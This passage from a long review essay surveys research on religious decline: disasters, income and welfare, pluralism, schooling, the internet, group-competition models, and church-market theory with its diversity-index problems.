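The tipping point fits the rich countries best. But Inglehart's surveys found the recent decline across most of the world, including countries where the old norms about family and sex are still dominant, and the tipping point can't explain the decline there. Part of the reversal may also come from the former communist countries, since most of them became more religious after their regimes fell and such a revival would eventually end. Counting countries also treats a tiny decline the same as a large one. It is also hard to tell whether new sexual norms drive people from religion or whether people who have already lost their faith stop following its rules.

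### Earthquakes, war and Covid-19

Disasters are the nearest thing researchers have to an experiment on how danger affects religion, because an earthquake strikes people regardless of how devout they are.

The economist Jeanet Sinding Bentzen matched answers to the World Values Survey with records of natural disasters in districts around the world. According to Molteni, she found that religiosity rose after earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions, especially in districts that such disasters seldom hit. Foreseeable disasters in districts where they were common had no such effect. This fits the idea that people turn to religion for reassurance, which they should need most when danger comes without warning.

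A New Zealand study by Chris Sibley and Joseph Bulbulia surveyed the same people in 2009 and 2011, and a large earthquake struck between the two rounds. Religious faith rose in the region hit hardest and fell in the rest of the country, which suggests that the earthquake caused the rise.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues surveyed people in Sierra Leone, Uganda and Tajikistan after civil wars. Those who had experienced more violence took part more in religious groups and rituals. Lang, Palíšek and Chvaja (2026), in *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God*, note that the effect of war was still visible several years after the fighting. Devout people may have been more likely to be caught up in the violence, for instance because fighters attacked particular communities, so Henrich and colleagues compared neighbours of the same religion and ethnic group.

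In her second study, Bentzen used Google data from around the world and found that searches for prayer rose by about 30% in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic. This is a large increase, but searching for a prayer takes little commitment, and the data can't show whether the people searching already believed.

Molteni concludes from research on disasters that the religious revivals that follow them are usually brief, and probably consist mostly of believers becoming more devout for a while. In Italy, people with Covid-19 cases in their family reported praying and attending services more, but only if they had had a religious upbringing. A Dutch study that followed the same people through the early pandemic found that religiosity was the most stable of all the attitudes it measured. In Germany, people prayed less and had less trust in a higher power during the second wave of infections.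 The September 11 attacks had only modest and short-lived effects on the faith of young Americans.

In hard times, a congregation can give practical help as well as comfort. The economist Daniel Chen found that Indonesian families hurt more by the financial crisis of the late 1990s took part more in communal Koran study and were more likely to send their children to Islamic schools, but did not take part more in other social activities. Chen concluded that religious groups had served as insurance, with members supporting each other through the crisis. If he is right, a welfare state could weaken religion by providing the same help, even if it did nothing to calm people's fears.

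These studies support Norris and Inglehart's claim that frightened people turn to religion. That claim matters less for explaining secularization than their other one, that safety makes people less religious, and this second effect must last for decades to explain the long decline. Either effect could occur without the other. The sociologist Ingrid Storm followed British households for years and found that people became less religious when their income rose, but did not become more religious when it fell. Sudden hardship may do little to make people religious if they never learned to pray.

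### Family income and lost faith in America

Testing Norris and Inglehart's claim about childhood requires data that follow people from their teens into adulthood. A study of 26 European countries approximated this by asking adults about their past. People whose parents had been out of work when they were 14 were more religious. People who had grown up during a violent conflict were also more religious, by about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

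Lang and colleagues used an American survey of 3,370 teenagers aged 13 to 17, who were first interviewed in 2002 and 2003, together with a parent. The teenagers were interviewed three more times, the last when they were 23 to 28. Lang and colleagues kept the 2,832 who came from Christian backgrounds and did not deny God's existence at the start, because they were studying loss of faith. They measured security by the parents' income at the first interview, in eleven bands from under $10,000 to over $100,000.

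About 5% of those from low-income families no longer believed in God by the last interview, compared with about 11% of those from high-income families. Lang and colleagues published their hypothesis and method before doing the analysis, which makes it less likely that they chose the method to get this result. The association became about a third weaker when they accounted for the family's ethnicity, the parents' education and religious practice, and other influences.

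Lang and colleagues call the association "rather small". Even among the richest group, about nine in ten did not say that they had stopped believing, so family income is a poor predictor of whether a teenager will lose faith. If income were the cause, giving every low-income family a high income would have raised disbelief among their children by about 6 percentage points. They also note that the share of all Americans who do not believe in God rose by about 19 points between 1990 and 2017. The figures cover different groups, but they suggest that growing prosperity could account for only a limited part of the rise.

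They also describe the effect as moderate on another measure. Their statistical model assumes that each person falls somewhere on an underlying scale of belief, and that this position determines whether they answer "yes", "unsure" or "no". The richest and poorest teenagers were 0.63 apart on this scale, which is a sizeable gap. But most American teenagers in 2002 believed so firmly that a shift of this size moved few of them all the way to "no".

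The study has several weaknesses. A third of the participants had dropped out by the last interview, and Lang and colleagues filled in missing answers with statistical estimates. The association was weaker in some alternative analyses. Family income also measures only part of what Norris and Inglehart mean by security. Rich and poor American teenagers all grew up in a country with internal peace and few infant deaths, the conditions their theory stresses most, so a comparison within one rich country could miss much of the effect of those conditions.

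How often the parents took part in religious rituals predicted the children's belief better than income did, as one would expect if children learn belief from their parents' visible acts. The young people's own income at 18 to 23 was not associated with whether they later believed. That fits the idea that security matters mainly in childhood, although many of them were still living on their parents' money at that age.

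### Welfare spending and church attendance

The welfare state should be a good test of the theory, since it exists to protect people from poverty, illness and old age. In 2004 Anthony Gill and Erik Lundsgaarde found that countries with higher welfare spending had lower church attendance. Scandinavia, with generous benefits and few worshippers, is the best-known example.

Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues objected in 2015 that such comparisons can mislead. Countries differ in many ways besides welfare. If Lutheran countries had low attendance long before they built their welfare states, and their Lutheran history also made them readier to fund benefits from taxes, high spending and low attendance would go together even if neither affected the other. A fairer test is whether attendance falls when the same country raises its spending, because its religious history stays the same.

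Te Grotenhuis and colleagues ran this test on a group of affluent European countries. According to Molteni's summary, when spending rose, attendance fell in some countries and grew in others, and the average effect was zero. Economic growth did seem to lower attendance.

Researchers who ran similar tests got conflicting results. Storm, studying a small group of European countries, found nearly the reverse. Rising social benefits went with falling attendance, while economic growth had no clear effect once she allowed for changes over time that affected all countries. Erik van Ingen and Nienke Moor, using Christian-majority countries from around the world, found that attendance fell as incomes and life expectancy rose, but not as social spending rose. Molteni's earlier study found that human development, life expectancy and inequality explained differences between countries but not changes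 within them. The results may differ partly because the studies covered different countries. But if rising security had a strong and fairly quick effect on religion, these studies should have agreed more.

In a study of 13 European countries, Jochen Hirschle found that economic growth was associated with less religious practice but had no effect on religious values. If growth weakened religion by making people feel safer, their beliefs should have weakened too. Attendance may have fallen instead because people found more enjoyable things to do on Sundays.

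Supporters of the theory reasonably reply that these tests look for the effect at the wrong time. If childhood conditions matter most, a pension reform will hardly change whether today's pensioners go to church. In the example of the country that became safe in 1950, a study covering 1980 to 2010 would show a 15-point fall in attendance and no change in security, so security would appear to have no effect even though it caused the entire fall.

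Zhirkov and Inglehart's study of 65 societies comes closest to a direct response. It found that religion declined faster in safer countries, which the theory predicts if safe childhoods take decades to affect a country's average religiosity. But Zhirkov and Inglehart measured each country's security only once, in the early 1990s, so they could not test whether countries became less religious after becoming safer. Something else that safe countries have in common could have caused the faster decline.

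The reply also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any failure to find an effect could mean that it hasn't appeared yet. Researchers can address this by linking each person's religiosity to conditions in their country when they were growing up, but few have done so, partly because good data on security seldom go back far enough.

### Past a certain level of safety

Molteni sorts the evidence by whether it concerns countries or individuals, and by whether researchers compared different cases or followed the same ones over time.

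| | Comparing different countries or people | Following the same ones over time |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Safer countries are clearly less religious | Studies of gradual change conflict; sudden disasters bring modest, mostly brief rises |
| Individuals | People in personal difficulty are slightly more religious, mainly if they had a religious upbringing | Only the death of a partner has a consistent effect, and it is small |

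Only the finding in the top left is firm. In one of Molteni's studies, even the death of a partner, the personal misfortune with the most consistent effect, raised the chance of attending services monthly and considering religion important by only about 4 percentage points. Religiosity differs much more between countries than between people within them. Rich and poor people alike tend to be religious in poor countries and secular in rich ones.

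Molteni argues that security matters up to a threshold. The difference in security between Rwanda and Sweden is enough to affect how much a society relies on religion, but the difference between France and Belgium is not. In a dangerous society where nearly everyone is religious, faith is the obvious way to cope, and parents teach it to their children. As life becomes safer and other kinds of help appear, some parents stop teaching it. Their children have no religious habits to fall back on in a crisis or to pass on, so the decline continues even if security stops rising.

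Such a threshold would explain several awkward findings. Studies of similar European countries would find little effect of security because all of those countries passed the threshold long ago. Disasters would bring only brief revivals there because too few people still know how to be religious. And religion would keep halving with each British generation, even through recessions and wars. But Molteni proposed the threshold to reconcile existing results, and nobody has shown where it lies, so the idea can fit almost any pattern.

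Muslim-majority countries are the clearest exception. Many have reached levels of development at which the theory predicts religious decline, yet Molteni finds little sign of it when he compares generations. He suggests that Islam has become so much a part of social and cultural identity there that people have reasons unrelated to danger for keeping it. But in some Muslim countries, such as Senegal, the young already attend worship less often than their elders, so the decline may only be delayed.

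Countries that become safe usually also get more schools, bigger cities and more government services, and researchers who include all of these in one analysis often can't tell which is responsible for secularization. Religious beliefs could also affect security, as in Max Weber's argument that Protestant beliefs helped make northern Europe rich.

### Values that security might strengthen

Norris and Inglehart's theory explains why beliefs that people hold for reassurance weaken as life becomes safer. Such beliefs need not be religious. Zhirkov and Inglehart suggest that millions of Germans turned to Nazism because defeat in the First World War, hyperinflation and the Depression had destroyed their sense of security. Communism attracted others by promising that scientific socialism would bring prosperity and justice. On this view, a secular ideology that promises protection should also lose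 its hold as people stop feeling threatened.

A dominant value system that offers something other than reassurance might not weaken at all as people become more secure. Inglehart argued for decades that people who grow up secure care less about order and material survival and more about what he called self-expression, which includes freedom of speech, equality between men and women, protecting the environment, and tolerance of gay people and foreigners. They can do so because a neighbour's way of life matters less when there is enough food for everyone. The same rise in security that reduces church attendance would then strengthen these values.

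The sociologist Robert Brym took this theory to predict that every country would move steadily towards self-expression, and he cited evidence of movement in the opposite direction as a refutation. Inglehart replied in *After Postmaterialism* that he had always tied the change to rising security. Where a generation grows up less secure than its parents, he would expect the shift to stall or reverse.

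The claim about self-expression rests on the same kind of evidence as the claim about religion and has the same problem, because secure generations are usually better educated too. But if Inglehart is right, security would weaken creeds that people embrace for protection and strengthen those that people value for giving them freedom. A long period of insecurity, whether from war or from automation that left many people without an income, would have the opposite effect, making people more inclined to follow strong leaders, conform to their group and distrust outsiders.

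## Exposure to other beliefs, schooling and science

Rich and poor people in the same country tend to be about equally religious, which suggests that people take their beliefs largely from those around them. Berger built his early theory of secularization on this idea.

### Why shared beliefs seem obvious

Berger (1967), in *The Sacred Canopy*, argued that a religion seems real to people only while those around them take it for granted. He called the surrounding people and their institutions the religion's plausibility structure. When it includes a whole society, children hear the same account of the world from parents, teachers, priests and judges, and hardly anyone has to defend it. A Crusader held captive among Muslims would lose this support, because nobody around him would confirm his Christianity, even if nobody had refuted it.

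Contact with other beliefs weakens people's own beliefs less if they have a reason to dismiss those who disagree. According to Berger, Hindus in classical India regarded outsiders as ritually impure and attributed their strange ideas to that impurity. A sane and decent neighbour is much harder to dismiss. Berger describes how people's way of holding their belief then changes. At first they simply know it is true. When enough others disagree, they need a deliberate effort of faith to overcome their doubts. Eventually they hold it as an opinion, or what Americans call a "religious preference", which they can drop as easily as they adopted it.

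Secular beliefs can also compete with a dominant religion. Berger argued that the Catholic Church in France faced little competition from the small Protestant minority but had to compete with working-class political movements and a secular middle class. He thought that secular world views also need a plausibility structure, so a political ideology or moral code that everyone shares should be open to the same doubts once some people reject it.

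Rulers and churches used to protect a religious monopoly by killing dissenters, as the Inquisition did, or by segregating them, as Muslim states did with Christians and Jews. Berger thought industrial economies had made this impractical because they depend on scientifically trained workers, mass communication and travel. AI-assisted censorship might make it practical again. Churches that have to win their members also start adapting their teaching to what people want at the time, so it no longer looks like eternal truth.

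### What Berger withdrew and what he kept

Berger gave up the claim that modern societies must become secular, but he still held that disagreement weakens certainty. In *Secularization Falsified* (First Things, 2008), he wrote that modernity is "not necessarily secularizing; it is necessarily pluralizing". He saw the world as religious except for Western and Central Europe and an international elite of highly educated people.

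These claims are compatible if people can keep believing without feeling certain. In 2014 Berger argued that most people move between religious and secular ways of thinking as the situation requires. For example, someone may pray before an operation and still choose the surgeon by her success rate.

The sociologist Detlef Pollack, in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Sociology of Religion*, replied that Berger had kept more of his old theory than he admitted. If modernization always brings pluralism, and pluralism always undermines certainty, then modernization must weaken religious conviction, which is the core claim of secularization theory. Pollack also doubted that people can keep religious and secular ways of thinking apart. People's political views need not affect whom they find attractive, but the belief that the dead will rise contradicts the belief that death is the end.

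Pollack's argument does not prove Berger's original view, because conviction can weaken without the number of believers falling. The argument is more persuasive over several generations, since parents who hold their faith as a preference will probably sacrifice less for it. If children learn belief from their parents' sacrifices, uncertainty in one generation would become disbelief in later ones. Researchers have tried to test Berger's idea by comparing more and less diverse counties and cities, but they disagree about what the results mean.

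### A model of two groups competing for members

Abrams, Yaple and Wiener (2018), in *A mathematical model of social group competition*, turned a similar idea into an equation. They divide a society into people with a religion and people without one, and assume that a group wins more converts if it is larger and if people think they would gain more from joining it. If *x* is the share of people who have a religion, it changes over time at the rate

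d*x*/d*t* = *c*(1 − *x*)*x*^*a* · *u* − *c* · *x*(1 − *x*)^*a* · (1 − *u*).

The first term is the flow of people into religion and the second is the flow out. In the first, 1 − *x* is the share of people who could still join, and *x*^*a* is the pull of the religious group's size. The exponent *a* sets how much size matters. The attraction of religion, *u*, runs from 0 to 1, and the attraction of having no religion is 1 − *u*. The value of *u* covers everything people think they gain from belonging, including social and economic benefits, security and agreement with their moral views. Rising security could therefore enter the model as a fall in *u*. The constant *c* sets the speed of change. Abrams and colleagues track the share without a religion instead, but the equation has the same form for either group.

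If *a* = 1, the equation simplifies to d*x*/d*t* = *c* · *x*(1 − *x*)(2*u* − 1). Joining and leaving are then both proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), and so to how often believers and non-believers would meet if people mixed at random. The sizes of the groups affect both flows equally, so which group grows depends only on *u*. If *u* is below 0.5, religion shrinks towards zero even if 99% of people belong to it at the start.

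If *a* = 2, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *c* · *x*(1 − *x*)(*x* − (1 − *u*)), which has a tipping point at *x* = 1 − *u*. If religion has an attraction of only 0.3, the tipping point is 70%. When 80% of people are religious, 38 people join for every 22 who leave, because the pull of the majority outweighs the greater attraction of leaving. When 60% are religious, 43 join for every 67 who leave. A religious majority therefore grows if it is above 70% and collapses if it is below.

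The table shows where the religious share ends up when *u* = 0.3. It includes a case where *a* is below 1, which makes small groups better at winning converts than their size would suggest.

| Value of *a* | If 90% are religious at the start | If 60% are | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Berger's picture of a society whose agreement protects its beliefs resembles the case where *a* is well above 1, but Abrams and colleagues estimated *a* at about 1. They fitted one value of *a* and one of *c* to 85 sets of census figures from nine countries or regions within them, including the Netherlands, Ireland and Canada, and let the attraction and the starting share differ for each set. The attraction of religion was estimated at 0.44 in the Netherlands and 0.30 in the Swiss canton of Schwyz.

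With the model's Dutch values, the ratio of religious to non-religious people halves about every 29 years. A religion that starts with 90% of the population would have 82% after 29 years, then 69%, 53%, 36% and 22% at the same intervals. Its share falls slowly at first and only later comes close to halving each generation. This fits the long British decline better than halving every generation from 1851 would. The model also forecast that nearly 70% of the Dutch would have no religion by mid-century. Working back from 70% in 2050 gives about 53% with no religion in 2020, close to the 54% that Hackett and colleagues measured.

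The good fit is weaker evidence about *a* than it seems, because values slightly above or below 1 fitted almost as well but lead to different long-run outcomes. At the Dutch level of attraction, religion would settle at 8% of the population if *a* were 0.9. If *a* were 1.1, a religion held by more than about 92% of people would never have declined. All nine countries were also becoming less religious. Such data would include few, if any, societies where near-universal agreement protected the dominant beliefs, so the fit doesn't rule out that such agreement keeps a value system in place.

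The model also assumes that the attraction of religion never changes, so the religious share can only move in one direction. It therefore can't describe a country like the United States, where the decline paused after about 2019, unless the attraction shifted. Abrams and colleagues accept that the attraction may change abruptly, and suggest that it fell when modern secular societies emerged. The model leaves out births, parents, competition between religions and people whose religion is only nominal.

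The model in Crokidakis (2024), *Nonequilibrium phase transitions and absorbing states*, includes a group of nominal believers. Committed believers can lose interest without anyone persuading them to. Nominal believers can then return to commitment or leave religion, depending on whom they meet, and committed believers can win back people who have left. Religion dies out if committed believers lose interest faster than they win people back. If they lose interest more slowly, committed, nominal and non-religious people can coexist indefinitely. When Crokidakis fitted the model to Presbyterian church membership in Northern Ireland, the rates were 0.043 for losing interest and 0.047 for winning people back, so religion would only just survive. But he fitted four rates to only seven figures, one for each decade from 1951 to 2011, and other combinations might fit about as well.

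### Mixed marriages, friends and the internet

A spouse of another faith is about the closest dissenter a person can have. Berger listed marriage within the group, along with separate schools and social life, among the ways minorities protect their beliefs. If disagreement between parents made religion look like a choice to their children, one religious parent should be much less than half as effective as two at passing it on.

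The British figures don't show a separate effect of disagreement between parents, because one churchgoing parent was about half as effective as two at passing on religion. People who marry outside their faith are probably less devout to begin with, which makes such an effect even harder to find.

Friendships are harder to interpret because people choose their friends partly for their beliefs. Berger pointed out that converts who want to keep their new faith have to leave their old companions and spend time with people who share it. Someone who is losing faith may likewise look for secular friends, so a link between secular friends and unbelief would not show which came first.

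The internet exposes people to other beliefs even if everyone in their town shares the same ones. In *Religious affiliation, education and Internet use*, the computer scientist Allen Downey (2014) compared the internet use and religious affiliation of 8,951 Americans surveyed between 2000 and 2010. He adjusted for religious upbringing, income, education and year of birth. For a college graduate born in 1970 and raised in a religion, the estimated chance of still having one was 88% with little internet use, 86% with at least two hours a week online and 81% with more than seven. Among people raised without religion, internet use made no clear difference, though the sample included only 686 of them.

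Downey then estimated how many Americans would have had a religion if nobody had used the internet. The result suggests that internet use could account for about 20% of the fall in religious affiliation between the 1980s and the 2000s, or 5.1 million people, though the estimate ranges from 1.8 to 7.2 million. The spread of college education accounted for about 5%, and the growing number of people raised without religion for about 25%. The rest was associated with being born later, which doesn't explain why affiliation fell.

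Internet use may lead people to leave their religion, but the survey can't show that it does. Downey argues that any hidden third cause would have to be new and growing in the 1990s and 2000s, as the internet was. That would be true of a cause of the whole trend, but a fixed trait such as curiosity could still make the same people more likely both to go online and to leave their religion. Internet use also can't explain the start of the decline, because the share of Americans without a religion had already risen from 7.1% in the 1980s to 10.2% in the 1990s, before most people were online.

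### An extra year of school

The best evidence on education comes from laws that forced some teenagers to stay in school. Simply comparing people with more and less schooling is misleading, because the kind of person who stays in school longer may also be more likely to join a church. In American surveys from 1972 to 2008, people who hadn't completed twelve years of school attended services least, even though attendance fell over those decades as education rose.

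In *The Effect of Education on Religion* (2013), the economist Daniel Hungerman used the fact that Canadian provinces raised the school-leaving age at different times. New Brunswick, for example, raised it from 12 to 16 in 1945, and Alberta from 15 to 16 in 1969. Hungerman compared people born in different years and provinces, using four censuses from 1971 to 2001 that covered 755,386 people. He measured how much the laws lengthened schooling and how much they changed religious affiliation in adulthood, then divided the second effect by the first. This method, called instrumental variables, counts only the schooling that the laws caused, which doesn't depend on a pupil's character.

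In Quebec, pupils who turned 14 in 1960 could leave school at once, but those who turned 14 in 1961 had to stay until they were 15. The younger group got just over 0.2 years more schooling on average, and the share without a religion was about one percentage point higher. That works out to about 5 percentage points for each extra year of school.

Across all the provinces, an extra year of school raised the share without a religion by between 4.4 and 5.7 percentage points. In an ordinary comparison of the same people, though, those with more schooling were more religious. Leaving out Quebec, which was changing quickly in the 1960s for many other reasons, hardly changed the estimate, but leaving out Alberta roughly halved it. There was also no sign that religion was already declining faster in provinces about to change their laws.

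Average schooling in Canada rose by about two years between 1971 and 2001, so Hungerman's estimate implies a rise of nearly 9 percentage points in the share without a religion, compared with an actual rise of about 12. This calculation assumes that everyone would respond as the affected teenagers did, who would otherwise have dropped out. An extra year at university might have a different effect.

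Other researchers have found similar effects with different data. *Education and religious decline* (Dilmaghani, 2019) used surveys from 1990 to 2011 to study the same Canadian laws and found that schooling reduced both affiliation and attendance. *Compulsory Schooling Laws and Formation of Beliefs* (Mocan and Pogorelova) examined reforms in 11 European countries, most of them in the 1960s and 1970s. People who had to stay in school longer called themselves less religious, attended services less and prayed less often. The effect on private prayer suggests that schooling changed more than what people put on a census form. Willard and Cingl found no effect of education on belief in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, but they used an ordinary comparison of the kind that gave Hungerman the wrong sign.

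These studies show that schooling can make people less religious, but they don't show why. Contact with other beliefs could be the reason, but Quebec ran separate Catholic and Protestant schools, so a Catholic teenager who stayed for an extra year would mostly have met other Catholics. Staying in school could also have made people less religious by leading to better jobs, since the same laws raised people's earnings. That would support the security explanation, but Lang and colleagues found that young Americans' own income did not predict whether they later lost their belief.

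### Does science displace faith?

Max Weber thought that science would gradually drive out religion by changing how people think. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, he observed that most people on a tram have no idea how it works. He considered them modern because they are confident that they could find out and that no mysterious forces are involved.

The sociologist Steve Bruce, a leading defender of secularization theory, thinks that direct conflicts between science and scripture have led few people to give up religion, and that technology matters more because it gives people fewer occasions to turn to religion. A farmer who can vaccinate his cattle has less need to pray for them. This is close to what Malinowski noticed about fishing and magic, and it suggests that science weakens religion partly by making people more secure.

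The evidence is against the strong claim that people give up religion because science has shown it to be false. The United States led the world in science for much of the twentieth century and stayed far more religious than Western Europe. In 1996 the historian Edward Larson and the writer Larry Witham repeated the psychologist James Leuba's survey of American scientists from some eighty years earlier. Scientists were less religious than the public both times, but the share who believed in a God who answers prayers had barely changed, at about four in ten.

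The studies of school-leaving laws do not support the strong version, because pupils who stayed in school longer learned many subjects besides science. Schooling may also teach people to ask for reasons, which would weaken any belief that rests mainly on custom. If so, it should weaken secular creeds as well as religious ones, except where schools successfully teach the creed.

### Keeping belief alive in a subculture

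Many believers in diverse societies are no less sure of their faith, contrary to what Berger's theory implies. In *American Evangelicalism* (1998), the sociologist Christian Smith used a national survey and long interviews to show that American evangelicals were more committed to their faith than other Protestants by most measures, even though they lived and worked among people who disagreed with them.

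Christian Smith's subcultural identity theory is that people do not need a whole society to confirm their beliefs. Berger compared religion to a canopy over everyone, but Smith thinks a small umbrella of friends, family and a congregation is enough. He also argues that disagreement can strengthen such a group, because people define themselves partly by how they differ from others. Evangelicals who feel that the surrounding culture is hostile therefore have a reason to stick together.

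Berger recognised in 1967 that a religion could survive in a smaller society within the larger one, but he thought this would be difficult. In *Secularism in Retreat*, he gave the Amish and Hasidic Jews in Brooklyn as examples of groups that need an immense effort to keep modern culture out. The evangelicals Christian Smith studied challenge this view because they didn't isolate themselves.

The model of competing groups helps show where the two disagree. Abrams and colleagues simulated a society made up of two cliques, with links inside a clique 100 times as common as links between them. The less attractive group still died out, only later. The delay depends on the logarithm of the amount of contact, so cutting contact to a hundredth of that low level would only about double the delay. But the model assumes that each group is equally attractive to people in both cliques. In these terms,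 Christian Smith's theory is that religion is more attractive to people inside the subculture. If it is attractive enough, they can keep their faith despite plenty of contact with outsiders.

A subculture of this kind can't keep a value system dominant, because it relies on the contrast with people who reject its beliefs. But it can make a minority last much longer. For example, in Pew's large surveys, evangelicals fell from 26% to 23% of American adults between 2007 and 2023–24, while mainline Protestants, whose churches are generally more liberal and less set apart from the surrounding culture, fell from 18% to 11%.

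## Competition between churches and the effect of monopoly

The evangelicals Christian Smith studied stayed committed even though they lived among people who disagreed with them. The sociologists Rodney Stark and Roger Finke and the economist Laurence Iannaccone made a stronger claim in religious market theory, which they developed in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that Americans stayed religious because they had so many churches to choose from, the same variety that Berger expected to weaken belief.

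### Churches as firms

Stark and Iannaccone (1994), in *A Supply-Side Reinterpretation of the "Secularization" of Europe*, describe churches as firms, believers as their customers and all the religious activity in a society as a market. They look to the churches to explain religious decline, because they think people's desire for religion hardly changes. Most other explanations ask why people stopped wanting religion.

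People want different things from a church. Some want strict rules and others tolerance, and some like emotional services that others would find embarrassing. No church can offer all of this, so where the state leaves religion alone, many churches appear and each specialises in a certain kind of believer. Together they attract more people than any one of them could. A single church can keep a monopoly only while the state uses force against its rivals, and even then the monopoly is never complete, as the heretics who surrounded the medieval Church at the height of its power show.

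A monopoly also makes the clergy idle. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that the clergy of established churches, particularly the Church of England, lived comfortably on their endowments and had stopped trying to keep people devout. Stark and Iannaccone argue that idleness does more harm in religion than in most trades, because much of what a church offers is intangible or lies in the distant future, so people need a lot of persuading.

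Scandinavia and the United States are the theory's standard cases. When Stark and Iannaccone wrote, Scandinavia's Lutheran clergy were civil servants who drew their salaries whether or not anyone came to church. American ministers lose their income if their congregations leave. In figures Iannaccone published in 1991, 43% of Americans attended church weekly, compared with 21% of West Germans and 14% of Britons. Australia and New Zealand were also built by immigrants, but their attendance was about 20%, which counts against the idea that immigration made Americans devout.

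On this view, Europe only looked secular. When a church has a monopoly, its symbols fill public life, with crucifixes in classrooms and priests blessing the fishing fleet. Once the state withdraws its support, the symbols disappear. Attendance may also drop for a time, because new churches need years to arrive, build ties with local people and lose their bad reputation, but then it should rise. Stark and Iannaccone proposed dropping the word "secularization" because they could find no country to which it applied.

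They also wrote that American religion showed no signs of decline. It has since gone through a long decline, with no new national church and no new restrictions on competition. Free entry therefore can't explain the decline, though it might still explain why the decline started later and from a higher level in the United States than in Europe.

### Why strict churches keep their members

In the United States, churches that demanded a great deal of their members were growing while easygoing ones shrank. Iannaccone explains this by comparing churches to firms. A firm that raises its price should lose customers unless its product also improves, and he argues that strictness improves what a church offers its members.

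Much of what people enjoy in a congregation, such as the singing, the company and the help when someone falls ill, comes from the other members. This invites free riding, because a person can enjoy them without contributing. A church can't easily measure each member's effort or sincerity, but it can see whether members wear distinctive clothes or refuse alcohol. Rules about such things put off people who only want the benefits.

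Suppose a congregation has 50 committed members who each give it four hours a week and 50 casual members who give nothing, so the average is two hours. Committed members get $10 worth of benefit for each hour of that average, or $20 a week. Casual members get $4 for each hour, or $8 a week. The church then bans alcohol, which costs every member $18 a week in lost enjoyment. The casual members leave because the ban costs them more than they gain from belonging. The average rises to four hours, so the committed members now get $40, or $22 after subtracting the cost of the ban, which is $2 more than before. The livelier church would be worth $16 a week to a casual member, still less than the cost of the ban, so the free riders don't come back.

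Bans on drinking, gambling or dancing also leave members with fewer other ways to spend an evening, so they may give more time to the church. Together these effects could explain why evangelical churches have lost a smaller share of their members than mainline ones. But the same sacrifices are credibility-enhancing displays, which should make members' children more likely to believe. Both accounts predict that strict churches will do better, so their success is no reason to prefer one account to the other.

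Makowsky (2010) points out in *A Theory of Liberal Churches* that the theory elegantly explains the success of strict sects but has trouble with groups that, like most churches, demand a moderate sacrifice.

The theory also has a limit that matters for any dominant value system. In the example, the church gained commitment by losing half its members. Participation across society rises only if the people it drove away join another church. A church that nearly everyone belongs to can't raise commitment this way without giving up its dominance.

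### The diversity index

To test whether competition fills churches, researchers compared places with many churches to places dominated by one. They usually measured variety with a diversity index,

*D* = 1 − Σ*s*²,

where *s* is each church's share of all church members. The index is the chance that two members picked at random belong to different churches. It is 0 if everyone belongs to the same church and approaches 1 if there are many small ones of equal size.

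In the first of three imaginary towns, 60% of residents belong to the largest church and 10% to each of two others, so participation is 80%. The churches' shares of members are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The squares of these shares add up to 0.59, so the index is 0.41. The other two towns differ from the first only in the size of some of their churches.

| Town | Largest church | Each of the two small churches | Participation | Diversity index |
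|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 80% | 0.41 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 40% | 0.63 |
| C | 60% | 2% | 64% | 0.12 |

Participation and the diversity index are calculated from the same church sizes, so they are bound to be related, even though nobody in these towns joined or left a church because of how many other churches there were. Comparing towns A and B suggests that diversity lowers participation, because the more diverse town has half the participation of the other. Comparing A and C suggests that diversity raises it. The correlation is negative if places differ mainly in the size of their largest church, and positive if they differ mainly in the size of their small churches.

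Voas, Olson and Crockett (2002), in *Religious pluralism and participation*, showed that this problem affects almost all of the earlier research. They found that several often-cited results were close to what chance would produce, and recommended abandoning nearly all the findings on both sides. They saw no compelling evidence that diversity has any effect on participation.

### How the dispute went wrong

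The dispute began with Finke and Stark's 1988 study of American cities in 1906. The more diverse cities had lower church membership, with a correlation of −0.40, the opposite of what their theory predicts. The relationship turned positive only after they adjusted for the Catholic share of each city's population.

Adjusting for the Catholic share means comparing cities where the Catholic Church is equally large. Such cities resemble towns A and C. If the biggest church is the same size everywhere, every extra member of a smaller church raises both participation and diversity, so the result must be positive. Kevin Breault objected in 1989 that the Catholic share and the diversity index were too closely correlated (−0.88) for the adjustment to make sense.

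Finke and Stark replied that Catholics were a special case because the Catholic Church allowed so much internal variety. They also claimed to have repeated Breault's analysis of American counties and found a positive result where he had reported a negative one, but they had calculated the index wrongly, which reversed its sign. Nobody discovered the mistake for about ten years, and in the meantime it made Breault look unreliable.

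In 1999 the sociologist Daniel Olson showed that Finke and Stark's result did not depend on anything particular to Catholics. He treated moderate Protestants, Jews and Mormons as a single denomination and adjusted for their combined share. The relationship between diversity and participation changed from negative to positive, as it had when Finke and Stark adjusted for the Catholic share.

Chaves and Gorski then reviewed the field in *Religious Pluralism and Religious Participation* (2001). They found 193 analyses in 26 publications and excluded those that covered only particular denominations, had the flaw Olson had identified, or gave too little information to check.

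| Relationship between diversity and participation | All 193 analyses | The 93 that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31% | 12% |
| Negative | 45% | 60% |
| No clear relationship | 24% | 28% |

The 11 remaining positive results came from four settings: New York State in 1865, Wales in 1851, Sweden in recent times and the 300 least populated American counties. Finke and Stark had argued that counties are too large to count as local markets, but only 27% of the sound analyses of towns and cities were positive.

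This review damaged a theory that claimed to hold everywhere. Most of the remaining results were negative, but Voas and colleagues showed a year later that these were no more reliable, so they do not firmly support Berger either. Chaves and Gorski had removed only the analyses in which adjusting for a large church forced a positive result. The arithmetic can produce a correlation of either sign without that adjustment, as it does in the three towns.

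### Diversity first, decline later

One way to improve the research is to compare each place with itself over time, as te Grotenhuis and colleagues did with welfare spending. *Religious Pluralism and Religious Adherence in U.S. Counties* did this with data from 1980 and 1990 and found that diversity and participation rose and fell together. This seems to support Finke and Stark, but the same pattern could appear even if neither caused the other. Towns A and C could be one town in two different years. If its small churches grow from 2% to 10% of residents, diversity and participation both rise. The study includes the caveat that the mix of denominations changed over the decade.

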